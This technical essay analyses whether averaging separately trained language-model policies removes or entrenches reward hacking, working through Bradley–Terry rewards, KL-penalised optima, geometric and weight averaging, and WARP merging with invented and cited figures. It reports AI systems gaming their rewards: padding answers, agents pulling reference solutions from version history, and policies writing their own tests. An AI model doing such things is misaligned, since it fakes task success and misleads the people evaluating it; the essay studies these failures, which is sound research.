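# Does averaging independently trained policies cancel reward hacking or preserve it?

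## Reward hacking and the two claims about averaging

Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers to prompts and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy for the reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. A policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The paper also showed that, over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant.

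One proposed remedy for reward hacking is to train several policies separately and average them. Averaging dilutes faults that are unique to individual runs, but it preserves a fault that all the runs share. In that case, people may also mistake the agreement among the runs for evidence that the behaviour is right.

### From preferences to a policy

Sometimes a program can score the answers, for instance by running tests on code. No such program exists for summaries or advice, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on human demonstrations, then train the reward model, and finally train the policy using the reward model's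 scores.

The reward model learns from pairs. A person reads two responses to one prompt and marks the better. The reward model r gives each response a number, and the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between the numbers into a probability:

P(y₂ preferred to y₁ | x) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

Here x is the prompt and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A one-point lead gives an answer a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The objective doesn't include the reason for a choice, so any feature that tends to accompany the preferred answer will earn points.

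Developers then train the policy π to maximise the average of r(x, y), minus a penalty β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). The reference policy π_ref is the model from which reinforcement learning starts. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's distribution of responses has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective has a known form, which Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use as their baseline:

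π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the reference policy gives two equally good answers equally often, and the reward model overrates one of them by one point. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy gives the overrated answer about seven times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, it does so about 22,000 times as often. These ratios would be the same if the answer deserved the extra point.

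Training also finds undeserved reward easily, because it samples many responses and reinforces the top scorers, which favours whatever the reward model overrates. As training continues, the policy drifts away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out dialogue pairs, the largest models averaged 69.2 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, yet models with such similar accuracy disagreed when they scored responses that optimization had selected.

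The KL penalty limits drift from the starting policy. This helps because reward hacking, as *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines it, occurs when the proxy and true reward are correlated under the starting policy but optimization breaks that correlation. However, the penalty doesn't correct errors in the reward model, and a heavy penalty blocks real improvement along with the hacking.

An experimenter needs two measures to detect reward hacking. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. The gold reward is a better measure that the experimenter keeps out of training, often a larger reward model or a strong language model acting as judge. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. The gold reward can also be flawed, and comparing it with the proxy would not reveal errors they share. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that their larger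 judge was trained on the same preference data as the small reward models and might share their errors, so they added a judge that was not trained on those data.

### A worked case: padding

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unknowingly mistake longer answers for more thorough ones. In the preference data used in *RRM* (2024), a paper on more robust reward models, about 60 percent of the preferred responses were the longer of the two, so always picking the longer response would predict the preference better than chance. Some of that preference for length is surely deserved, since a fuller answer is often better, but a reward model cannot learn how much from the pairs alone.

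The bias toward longer responses carries over into the reward model's scores. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots the lengths of 4,000 responses against their scores from an ordinary reward model and finds a strong correlation. Training on such scores then passes the bias to the policy. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and Xu (2023) found that reward gains during RLHF came largely from longer responses, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the fine-tuned starting model.

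With enough training, the answers get worse. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, on an unmodified reward. The average length of its answers rose from 899 to 2,008, and a judge preferred them to the starting model's in under half a percent of comparisons. Length alone doesn't explain this result, since their proposed method also lengthened the answers, to 1,207, and won about 71 percent of comparisons after a correction for length.

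### Where the fault comes from

A run is one complete training of a policy or a reward model, with its own random seed, data order or settings. If a policy learns to pad its answers, the cause may be chance variation in that run or something all the runs shared.

Luck affects a policy's training run through the seed, the order of the prompts and the responses the policy happens to try. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured the effect of this luck on programming problems where the policy could write the function that tested its own solution. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model ten times under each of eight recipes and recorded the step at which at least half of the sampled responses were hacks. When they used five runs of a recipe to predict the median step for the other five, their predictions were off by 23.5 percent on average. Prompt order also affected the timing,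 and more attempts per prompt could make the hack appear earlier.

The task contained the loophole in every run, so the runs here differed mostly in when the exploit appeared. An exploit can therefore seem unique to one run just because the experimenter stopped the others too soon.

Chance also affects how a reward model turns out. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of sixteen responses was best. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed gave higher scores to each other's top choices, which suggests that some errors come from pretraining and persist across fine-tuning runs.

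Other causes of reward hacking remain when the seed changes. One is preference data. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) note in *WARM* that tired or confused labelers fall back on length, bullet points or politeness. Another is task design. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), coding agents searched the project's version history or downloaded the source code to get the reference solution instead of writing their own. Any run in that environment could have reached the same files. A faulty checker likewise exposes every run to the same exploit. Li and colleagues deliberately built a checker for single-digit multiplication that accepted a designated wrong answer as well as the right one.

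A run-specific exploit is a hack that only one run learns, while a shared exploit is one that all or most runs learn. The same error can produce either, depending on what the experimenter varies. For example, a quirk that one reward model acquired by chance can produce a shared exploit if ten policies are all trained on that model, but a run-specific exploit if each policy is trained on a different reward model.

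| Source of the fault | Several policies, one reward model | Several reward models, one set of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's seed, prompt order, sampling | differs | does not apply |
| Reward model's seed and data order | shared | differs |
| Pretraining | shared | shared, unless each has its own |
| Preference data | shared | shared |
| Task design | shared | shared |
| Faulty checker in place of a reward model | shared | does not apply |

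Averaging policies and averaging reward models are thus different operations that can remove different things. They also happen at different points in training. Reward models are averaged before a policy is trained against them, and that training can find the errors that remain in the average. Policies are averaged after each has been trained against a reward model, and the averaged policy isn't optimized further unless training resumes.

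Two Google DeepMind papers show the contrast between averaging reward models and averaging policies. WARM averages the parameters of several reward models and trains a policy on the result. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), presented as WARM's counterpart, averages policies that were trained on a single reward model and differed only in the order of their prompts. WARP used the largest reward model available, so there was no better one to serve as a gold reward. Most of the evidence on averaging and hacking comes from reward models, and extending it to policies relies on argument alone.

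### Faults that cancel, or runs that converge

The case for averaging is that independent runs learn to exploit different errors in the reward model. The reward model has many errors, and which ones a run finds depends on what it happened to sample early in training. Every run learns the useful behaviour, because every run is rewarded for it. Averaging should therefore keep the behaviour the runs share and weaken the exploits that are particular to each run, even if nobody knows in advance what the errors are.

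WARM formalizes this for reward models. In its simplified model, each run learns a given feature with probability p, and averaging the parameters of many runs leaves that feature with strength proportional to p². A feature that one run in ten learns keeps a hundredth of its full strength, while a feature that every run learns keeps all of it.

However, the formula is the same whether the feature is good or bad. Ramé and colleagues support WARM with research on invariance, where features that predict well across several domains tend to be causal. But repeated runs on one dataset don't test features across several domains. If the data favor longer answers, they do so under every seed. The WARM paper concedes that the method leaves some "spurious correlations or biases inherent in the preference data", which Roger Montti quoted in *Search Engine Journal*.

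The strongest support for the opposing claim, that optimization drives every run to the same flaw, is the formula for the optimal policy. The reward, the reference policy and β determine exactly one best policy, whatever the random seed, and each run tries to reach it. On this view, better optimizers and longer training bring the runs closer to that policy and therefore to each other. If the reward model gives its highest scores to an exploit, independence between the runs only delays their convergence on it. Averaging keeps the exploit and removes the disagreement that might have revealed it. In a real example from Eisenstein and colleagues, every reward model in an ensemble gave a high rating to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question.

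The multiplication experiment gives some support to each side. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, wrong answers held about 13 percent of the probability on accepted answers before training. After training, that share ranged from 2 to 56 percent across ten runs, which looks like scatter that averaging could reduce. When Li and colleagues tripled the learning rate, all ten runs moved towards the wrong answer, by 60 percentage points on average. The model is tiny and the flaw artificial, but the result suggests that whether a flaw counts as noise can depend on how aggressively the model is trained.

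### Three meanings of "entrench"

The worry that averaging entrenches an exploit can simply mean that the exploit survives, so the averaged policy hacks about as often as its members did. This is already a problem when the members share an exploit, because the developer has paid for several training runs without removing it.

It can also mean that the exploit's share of behaviour grows, so the averaged policy hacks more often than its members did on average. An exploit's share of all responses can grow even when its ratio to correct answers stays the same. Take a reference policy that answers correctly 40 percent of the time, gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts 5 percent of the time, and fails otherwise. Training to the optimum with a vanishing KL penalty removes the failures and leaves 89 percent correct answers and 11 percent accepted wrong ones. The exploit's share of all responses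 has more than doubled, but there are still eight correct answers for each hack. Li and colleagues call this pattern inheritance from the starting model, as opposed to amplification, where training changes the ratio. Either can happen before averaging, so a fair test compares the averaged policy with its members, not with the reference policy.

The third meaning concerns later training. In WARP, Ramé and colleagues move the old starting point 30 percent of the way towards the merged model and start another round of training there. At first, the KL penalty in that round measures distance from a model that may already contain part of the exploit, so keeping that part incurs no penalty. A habit learned on one task can also carry over to others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested models on harder programming problems outside their training and measured how many of the solutions that passed the visible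 tests had cheated. After reinforcement learning, the rate reached 14 percent in one model and 10 percent in two others.

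## Three ways to average policies, worked through with numbers

Suppose a developer has trained M policies, π₁ to π_M, from the same reference policy and wants to combine them. The simplest way is a mixture: for each response, pick one policy at random and let it write the whole response. The probability of a response y to a prompt x is then the ordinary mean of the members' probabilities:

π_mix(y | x) = (1/M) · Σᵢ πᵢ(y | x)

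The geometric average takes the mean of the log-probabilities instead. The resulting numbers usually add up to less than one, so a constant C(x) rescales them:

π_geo(y | x) = (1/C(x)) · exp((1/M) · Σᵢ log πᵢ(y | x))

Weight averaging works on the parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. If policy i has parameters θᵢ, the averaged model has parameters

θ_avg = (1/M) · Σᵢ θᵢ

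and its probabilities are whatever a network with those parameters produces. The networks must have the same architecture. Weight averaging is the cheapest of the three to use, because the result is a single model. A mixture has to store all M models, and a geometric average has to run all of them for every word it writes.

### Three runs that share an exploit

The numbers in this example are invented. Three runs answer one prompt, and each gives the good answer with probability 0.60 and uses a shared exploit with probability 0.30. Each also has a quirk, a run-specific exploit that it uses with probability 0.08 and that the other two runs each use with probability 0.01.

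| Response | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mixture | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| Shared exploit | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.3125 |
| Quirk of run 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Quirk of run 2 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Quirk of run 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| All quirks | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0625 |

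The mixture spreads the quirks more evenly, but they still make up a tenth of all responses. Any mixture's rate of a behaviour is exactly the mean of its members' rates, so mixing can't reduce the average rate of hacking. It only protects a developer from the bad luck of deploying the worst run.

The geometric average does reduce the quirks. Each quirk gets the cube root of 0.08 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is 0.02, so the three together get 0.06. The good answer and the shared exploit keep 0.60 and 0.30. These numbers add up to 0.96, and dividing each by 0.96 gives the last column of the table.

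Averaging has therefore raised the probability of the shared exploit from 0.30 to 0.3125, entrenching it in the narrow sense that the averaged policy uses it more often than its members did. But the probability of the good answer grew by the same proportion, so the averaged policy still gives two good answers for each use of the shared exploit, and the total probability of hacking fell from 0.40 to 0.375.

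A low probability in one run lowers the geometric average more than it lowers the mixture. If the other two runs had given a quirk a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the cube root would have been below 0.001. The same effect reduces an exploit that most runs share if one run lacks it. Suppose run 3 had not learned the shared exploit and gave it a probability of only 0.01, with the difference going to the good answer. The mixture would then use the exploit 20 percent of the time and the geometric average about 11 percent.

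Unfortunately, the geometric average vetoes good behaviour just as effectively. If only one run had discovered the right answer to a hard problem, the average would suppress that answer exactly as it suppresses a quirk. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives an identity that makes the point more general. Of all possible policies P, the geometric average has the smallest total KL divergence KL(P ‖ πᵢ) from the members. It is the best compromise between the runs in that sense, but this criterion doesn't take into account which of them was right.

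### Averaging policies averages their rewards

The table takes the probabilities as given. To see what averaging does to errors in the reward, suppose that run i had its own reward model rᵢ and reached the ideal policy for it. In logarithms, the formula for the KL-penalised optimum from the previous section becomes a sum, where Zᵢ(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

log πᵢ(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + rᵢ(x, y)/β − log Zᵢ(x)

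Now take the mean over the runs. The first term is the same in every run, so it stays as it is. The second becomes r̄(x, y)/β, where r̄ is the mean of the M rewards. The third doesn't depend on the response, so the rescaling absorbs it. What remains is

π_geo(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r̄(x, y)/β)

This is the ideal policy for the mean reward, so a developer who trains M policies on M reward models and takes their geometric average gets the same policy as one who averages the reward models and then trains once.

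*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) derives the identity for any weighted sum of rewards. The identity is exact if every run reaches its ideal policy and all runs share the same reference policy and β. If β differs between runs, each reward is divided by its run's β before averaging (rᵢ/βᵢ), so a run with a weaker KL penalty counts for more.

The identity also explains the quirks in the example. Run 1 uses its own quirk eight times as often as the other runs do. If different reward models caused this, run 1's model overrates the quirk by β · ln 8, or about 2.08β, compared with the other two. The mean reward overrates it by a third of that, or β · ln 2. This makes the quirk twice as likely as it would be without the error, rather than eight times as likely, so its probability before rescaling is 0.02. All three reward models overrate the shared exploit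 by the same amount, so their mean does too.

Liu and colleagues mainly use the formula to blend a trained policy with its own reference policy. An equal geometric average of the two is the optimal policy under a KL penalty twice as large. This blend halves the effect of every reward difference, so it weakens both a shared exploit and the behavior that deserved its higher reward.

### When all the runs use one reward model

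Now let every run use the same reward model r. Then r̄ is r, and the geometric average is the single ideal policy that every run was trained toward. *EXACT* (2026) derives the uniqueness of this policy from the strict concavity of the objective. Averaging identical policies gives the same policy back, so it removes none of the reward model's errors.

Real runs fall short of the ideal, but *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that if a policy stays within a given KL limit and earns nearly as much reward as the best policy within that limit, its distribution must be close to the best policy's. Two well-optimized runs with the same reward model and KL limit are therefore also close to each other.

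To see what averaging can still correct, write each run's log-probability as the ideal value plus an error:

log πᵢ(y | x) = log π*(y | x) + δᵢ(y | x)

The error of the geometric average is the mean of the δᵢ, up to rescaling. If one run overuses a response and another underuses it, the errors cancel, and the average moves closer to π*. But π* is the optimum for the flawed reward. If the response the reward model scores highest is an exploit that some runs haven't fully learned, moving closer to π* means using the exploit more.

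*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the remaining error. If every run's log-probabilities are within L of the ideal, and both the runs and the ideal policies are within a KL divergence C of the reference policy, the geometric average falls short of the best achievable objective by at most 2e^C · L. That objective is the proxy reward minus the KL penalty, so a policy can satisfy the bound and still be hacking the reward.

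The errors δᵢ also need not cancel, since all the runs may miss the ideal in the same direction. In the multiplication experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted a different wrong answer on each of the 64 problems. At the learning rate they selected, wrong answers fell from about 13 percent of accepted answers to 2.5 percent, averaged over ten runs. The ideal policy would have kept the share at its starting level. The share fell because one set of parameters serves all the problems, so when the checker rejects an answer on one problem, training also lowers that answer's probability on the others. All ten runs suppressed these wrong answers at the three lowest learning rates, and all ten amplified them at the two highest. Averaging the ten policies would have preserved either effect.

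More direct evidence on averaged policies comes from *Rewarded soups* (Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained image-captioning models on standard metrics that score a caption by its overlap with human-written ones. These metrics are imperfect proxies, and training on one can lower a model's score on another. Averaging models trained on the same metric with different settings did not fix the mismatch between the training metric and the one a user cares about, but averaging models trained on different metrics reduced it. The experiment involved a mismatch between two standard metrics, not a planted exploit, but the result is what the identity predicts.

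### Whole responses and single tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time rather than choosing among whole responses, and nobody can compute C(x) over every possible text. So in practice, developers average at each token. Each model gives every candidate token a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Applying softmax to the mean of the models' logits gives exactly the geometric average of their next-token probabilities.

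Geometric averaging token by token does not exactly match the geometric average over whole responses, because it sets each token's probability without accounting for later disagreement between the runs. Suppose two runs both begin with A or B, with equal probability. After A, they agree completely. After B, run 1 continues with c 90 percent of the time and d 10 percent of the time, and run 2 does the reverse. The geometric average over whole responses begins with B only 37.5 percent of the time, because it lowers the probability of responses on which the runs disagree. The token-by-token version begins with B half the time. It therefore tends to be less effective against a quirk that starts with an innocuous first sentence.

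Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by comparing their token-by-token blends with models retrained at the corresponding KL penalty. The two behaved similarly when the blend lay between the reference policy and the trained one. They differed more when the blend extrapolated beyond the trained policy, which plain averaging never does.

### Averaging the parameters

The identity doesn't directly apply to weight averaging, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. Analyses of weight averaging usually start from what *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls a task vector, a model's parameters after fine-tuning minus its parameters before. Run i has the task vector τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, where θ₀ are the reference policy's parameters and θᵢ are the parameters after run i.

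Split each task vector into two parts, τᵢ = s + eᵢ. The shared part s is the average task vector over all the seeds a developer might have used, and eᵢ is whatever is specific to run i. The mean of M runs is then

θ_avg = θ₀ + s + (1/M) · Σᵢ eᵢ

So far this is exact. Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged, whether it encodes a useful skill or an exploit. Each run-specific part shrinks to 1/M of its size. If the M parts are independent, their sum is typically √M times as long as one of them, so the total run-specific part shrinks by a factor of √M. It keeps 58 percent of its length with three runs and 32 percent with ten. If the parts are correlated, they shrink less. This partial cancellation also makes the averaged task vector shorter than the individual ones, which some merging methods, such as spherical interpolation, correct for.

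Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, found almost exactly this pattern in image classifiers. They fine-tuned one pretrained model 50 times with different seeds and used the average of all 50 as the centre. A single model lay 13.13 units from the centre. The average of two models lay 9.19 units away (the square-root rule predicts 9.29), the average of three 7.44 (predicted 7.58), and the average of five 5.63 (predicted 5.87). The measured distances are slightly smaller than predicted, probably because the centre was itself an average of such models. Accuracy rose from 79.7 percent for a single model to 80.6 percent for the average of 50.

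These classifiers learned from labelled images, with no reward to exploit. There is less evidence about the shared part in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training changes only some of a model's parameters, and that two runs with different seeds had about 60 percent of their changed parameters in common, well above chance. But two runs can change the same parameter in opposite directions, so the overlap doesn't show how large s is.

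### From parameters back to behaviour

Shortening the run-specific part helps only if the behaviour changes accordingly, which it does for small changes. If the task vectors are short enough, the logits change almost linearly with the parameters, so a model with the mean task vector produces roughly the mean of the members' logits. As shown above, averaging the logits gives the token-by-token geometric average. In the three-run example, weight averaging would then cut the quirks and keep the shared exploit, as in the last column of the table. Ramé and colleagues show that the error in this approximation grows with the square of the distance between the models.

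Shi and colleagues point out that the approximation is exact when the models differ only in a final linear layer, since averaging their parameters is then the same as averaging their logits. Fine-tuning usually changes far more than that layer. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives some indirect support for the linear approximation. It tracked parameters and token-level outputs during reinforcement learning in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and a straight line in training time explained more than 70 percent of the variation in every configuration. But this result describes the path of a single run, and averaging depends on the parameter space between runs.

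Weight averaging can fail even when the members behave identically. A transformer's attention layers compare tokens by multiplying two matrices, the queries and the keys. Flipping the sign of both leaves their product unchanged, so the model behaves the same. But averaging the flipped model with the original cancels both matrices to zero. Shi and colleagues give this example of merging failing, and they prove that, in general, no weighted average of the parameters is guaranteed to give the best policy for a combination of rewards.

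### Linear mode connectivity

Models with a common starting point rarely end up in such a position. The standard test measures the error along the straight line between two trained models in parameter space. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, define the error barrier as the highest error on the line minus the mean error of its two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected, and averaging them is safe by that measure of error.

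Researchers trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random starting parameters, but with the data in a different order. For all but the smallest network, mixing the two models' parameters raised the error to the level of random guessing. The researchers then trained a single network for a while, copied it, and trained the copies separately. The copies could be mixed without this rise in error if they were made after 3 percent of training for one network, and 20 percent for a larger one. So the models need to share some training as well as their random starting parameters.

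*Task Vector Descent* (2026) says fine-tuned language models tend to be connected because they share a long pretraining history and have so many parameters, but warns that neither guarantees a safe merge. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested models that had learned to answer in French, German or Spanish by two different routes, either from example answers or by imitating a model instructed to use that language. In all 33 pairs, the model halfway between the two still used the target language at a rate above 0.87. Moving the same distance in a random direction never preserved the behaviour. A shared exploit could plausibly survive averaging too, even if the runs learned it in different ways, but this experiment included no exploits.

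Model soups are the best-known use of this property. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned an image classifier 72 times with varied settings. A uniform soup averages the parameters of all the models. A greedy soup starts from the best one and adds another only if accuracy on held-out data doesn't fall. They also built an ensemble that averages the models' logits, which for a classifier is precisely the geometric average. Their results therefore compare two of the three kinds of averaging on the same models:

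| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Logit ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The uniform soup did worse than the best single model on ImageNet, the standard test. Wortsman and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to high learning rates, which can create an error barrier between models. The greedy soup avoids these failures by leaving those models out. This remedy is risky in reinforcement learning because it depends on the held-out measure. If a developer uses the proxy reward to choose policies for the soup, a policy that hacks that reward well will look worth including.

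Wortsman and colleagues also derive a formula for the difference in loss between the two methods. For an equal average of two models, the soup's loss minus the ensemble's is roughly (V − H)/8. V measures how much the two models' logits differ across the answers to which the soup assigns substantial probability, and H is the curvature of the loss along the line between the models. V is small when the models are similar or when the soup assigns nearly all its probability to one answer. H is positive, which favours the soup, when the loss curves upward like a bowl. The approximation is unreliable for the models trained with the highest learning rate.

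Rewarded soups apply the idea to reinforcement learning, with a different reward for each policy. Ramé and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA to summarise text, once with a reward model for completeness and once with one for factual accuracy. Averaging the two policies' parameters in varying proportions gave nearly the same range of trade-offs as training a new policy on each blend of the two rewards. The averaged policies did slightly worse on news articles and slightly better on Reddit posts. This is close to what the identity predicts for the geometric average, even though Ramé and colleagues averaged parameters. But they scored the results with the same reward models they had used in training, so an exploit of those models would have counted as success.

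They expect weaker results when the rewards conflict outright, because the policies are then further apart. Shi and colleagues combined policies for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and found that averaging logits produced 12.8 percent more reward overall than averaging parameters.

A common starting point doesn't always prevent a barrier either. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) merged versions of one model trained on mathematics with different methods. The loss on the correct answer changed smoothly between some pairs, but between the RIFT and DPO versions it rose sharply past the midpoint, from 3.82 to 7.06 and then 8.64. DPO teaches a model to write longer solutions, which inflates this measure, but the paper concludes that the merge destroys the solution even allowing for that. A merge like this might well reduce hacking, because a broken model can't carry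 out an exploit any better than it can do the task. A drop in the hacking rate after weight averaging is therefore good news only if the gold reward hasn't fallen.

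## Language model policies averaged after training on one reward signal

WARP comes close to a direct test of averaging policies. Ramé and colleagues trained policies separately on one reward model, merged their parameters, then trained again from the merged policy. Because they had no gold reward, a higher score for a merged policy could mean better answers or better exploitation of the reward model. They did measure padding, a familiar exploit, over several rounds of merging.

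### How WARP works

WARP averages parameters at three points in each round. During training, the KL penalty measures the distance from an anchor instead of a fixed reference policy. The anchor is a moving average of the policy's own parameters. After every training step, the anchor moves 1 percent of the way towards the current policy:

θ_anchor ← 0.99 · θ_anchor + 0.01 · θ_policy

The anchor begins at the starting policy and then lags behind the policy being trained. The penalty therefore restrains sudden changes but lets the policy move far from where it started over thousands of steps. With a fixed reference, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 when β was 0.1 and at about −0.46 when β was 0.01. The reward went higher with the moving anchor. With no penalty, the reward rose very quickly, but the KL divergence reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, and Ramé and colleagues attributed most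 of that rise to hacking.

Once the separate runs finish, WARP merges them by spherical interpolation. For two policies with task vectors τ₁ and τ₂, the formula is

θ_merged = θ_start + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · τ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · τ₂

Here Ω is the angle between the task vectors and λ is the weight on the second policy. If the task vectors are equally long, spherical interpolation preserves their length, unlike plain averaging. WARP applies the formula to each of the model's 28 layers separately.

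Finally, WARP moves the merged model part of the way back to where the round began:

θ_next = (1 − η) · θ_start + η · θ_merged

Ramé and colleagues usually set η to 0.3 and start the next round from θ_next.

The model was Gemma 7B, and the runs differed only in the order of their prompts. By default, each round merged two policies with equal weight. The first of the five rounds lasted 9,000 steps, the next two 7,000 each, and the last two 5,000 each. In a separate experiment, Ramé and colleagues merged up to five policies.

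### More reward at the same distance

The merged policy earned more reward than either of the two policies it averaged. Varying η produced a range of policies between the merged policy and the starting policy, which earned more reward at a given KL divergence than the individual runs had at any point in training. Merging more policies improved this trade-off further, and so did each new round, although the gains shrank. Averaging four late checkpoints from a single run did not help, so the benefit seems to depend on training the policies separately.

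There is a reasonable argument that averaging should reduce hacking. Ramé and colleagues say their reward model tracks human preferences well only at low KL divergence from the starting model, so a policy that earns the same reward while staying closer to that model should be more trustworthy.

Even when a reward is flawed, its ideal policy has the best possible trade-off between that reward and KL divergence. If padding earns reward with little increase in KL divergence, the policies with the best trade-off will pad their answers. A better trade-off could therefore come from less hacking or from more efficient hacking.

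Partly for this reason, Ramé and colleagues also compared their policies' answers side by side with those of other models. An answer judged "much better" scored 1.5, "better" 1 and "slightly better" 0.5, with the same numbers negative for losses and zero for a tie. The average scores against Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open-weight model, were:

| Policy | Score against Mixtral |
|---|---|
| One run with a moving anchor, no merging | 0.07 |
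| WARP, round 1 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.17 |

The first round of merging added 0.06, equivalent to turning 12 percent of comparisons from ties into narrow wins. This is the paper's best evidence that merging improved the answers and not only the reward. But the paper reports no correction for length, and a judge biased towards long answers would also favour a policy that pads its answers.

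After round 3, the scores stopped rising, while the trade-off between reward and KL divergence kept improving. Overoptimization would begin like this, but the last three scores differ so little that the differences could easily be noise.

Padding does less to raise scores on benchmarks with checkable answers. The round 3 policy scored 66.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Gemma 7B 1.1 scored 55.6. But Gemma 7B 1.1 was a separately trained release, not an unmerged WARP run, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of merging.

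### What spherical interpolation amplifies

When the two policies have equal weight, λ is ½ and both coefficients in the formula are sin(Ω/2) / sin Ω. Since sin Ω = 2 · sin(Ω/2) · cos(Ω/2), each coefficient simplifies to 1 / (2 · cos(Ω/2)). Now split each task vector into a shared part s and a run-specific part, as in the previous section, so that τ₁ = s + e₁ and τ₂ = s + e₂. The merged task vector is

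τ_merged = [1 / cos(Ω/2)] · s + [1 / (2 · cos(Ω/2))] · (e₁ + e₂)

Spherical interpolation multiplies the shared part by 1/cos(Ω/2) and each run-specific part by half that. When Ω is 90 degrees, the multipliers are 1.41 and 0.71, compared with 1 and 0.5 for a plain average. Both parts are larger than under plain averaging but in the same proportion, and the shared part is also larger than it was in either run.

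If log-probabilities change roughly in proportion to the parameters, spherical interpolation makes the merged policy use a shared exploit more than either original policy did. Suppose each run makes an exploit four times as common relative to a neutral response that training doesn't affect. A plain average keeps this factor at 4, while spherical interpolation at 90 degrees raises it to 4^1.41, or about 7.1. If only one run learned the exploit, the plain average reduces the factor to 2 and spherical interpolation reduces it to about 2.7.

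The merge scales up good behaviour as well. Under an ordinary KL penalty, multiplying every change in log-probability by 1.41 has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient β by 1.41. If two policies behaved identically but had task vectors at right angles, merging them would act like training one policy with a 29 percent weaker penalty. The proxy reward would go up even though no errors had cancelled.

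The effect grows with the number of policies. WARP merges them one at a time, giving the Mth policy a weight of 1/M. With five task vectors at right angles to one another, this multiplies the shared part by about 2.2 and the specific parts by between 0.31 and 0.54. The experiments are consistent with this, since merging more policies mainly raised the reward with spherical merging and mainly lowered the KL divergence with plain averaging.

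Plain averaging lowered the KL divergence. If the runs had changed their outputs in exactly the same way, averaging would have left the divergence about where it was. The runs must therefore have differed in behaviour to some extent, and averaging cancelled some of that drift. The experiment can't show whether any of the cancelled drift was hacking.

### Why different weights can mean the same behaviour

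The angles in WARP were close to 90 degrees. Ramé and colleagues contrast this with supervised fine-tuning, where earlier work found angles between 40 and 80 degrees. They suspect the difference arises because each reinforcement learning policy trains on its own responses. The larger angles might suggest that the runs learned different things and so had few exploits in common.

Two runs can learn the same behaviour even if their task vectors are at right angles. For example, a model might have two parameters, a and b, and output their sum. One run raises a by 1 and the other raises b by 1, so both raise the output by 1. A plain average raises each parameter by 0.5, which also raises the output by 1. Spherical interpolation raises each parameter by 0.71, which raises the output by 1.41. Two runs of a large network could likewise learn the same exploit through different parameters, and merging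 would then keep it.

Task vectors can also have a substantial shared part even when they are nearly at right angles. If the run-specific parts are at right angles to each other and to s, the cosine of the angle between the task vectors equals the squared length of s divided by the squared length of a task vector. With a cosine of 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees, the shared part would be 32 percent as long as each task vector.

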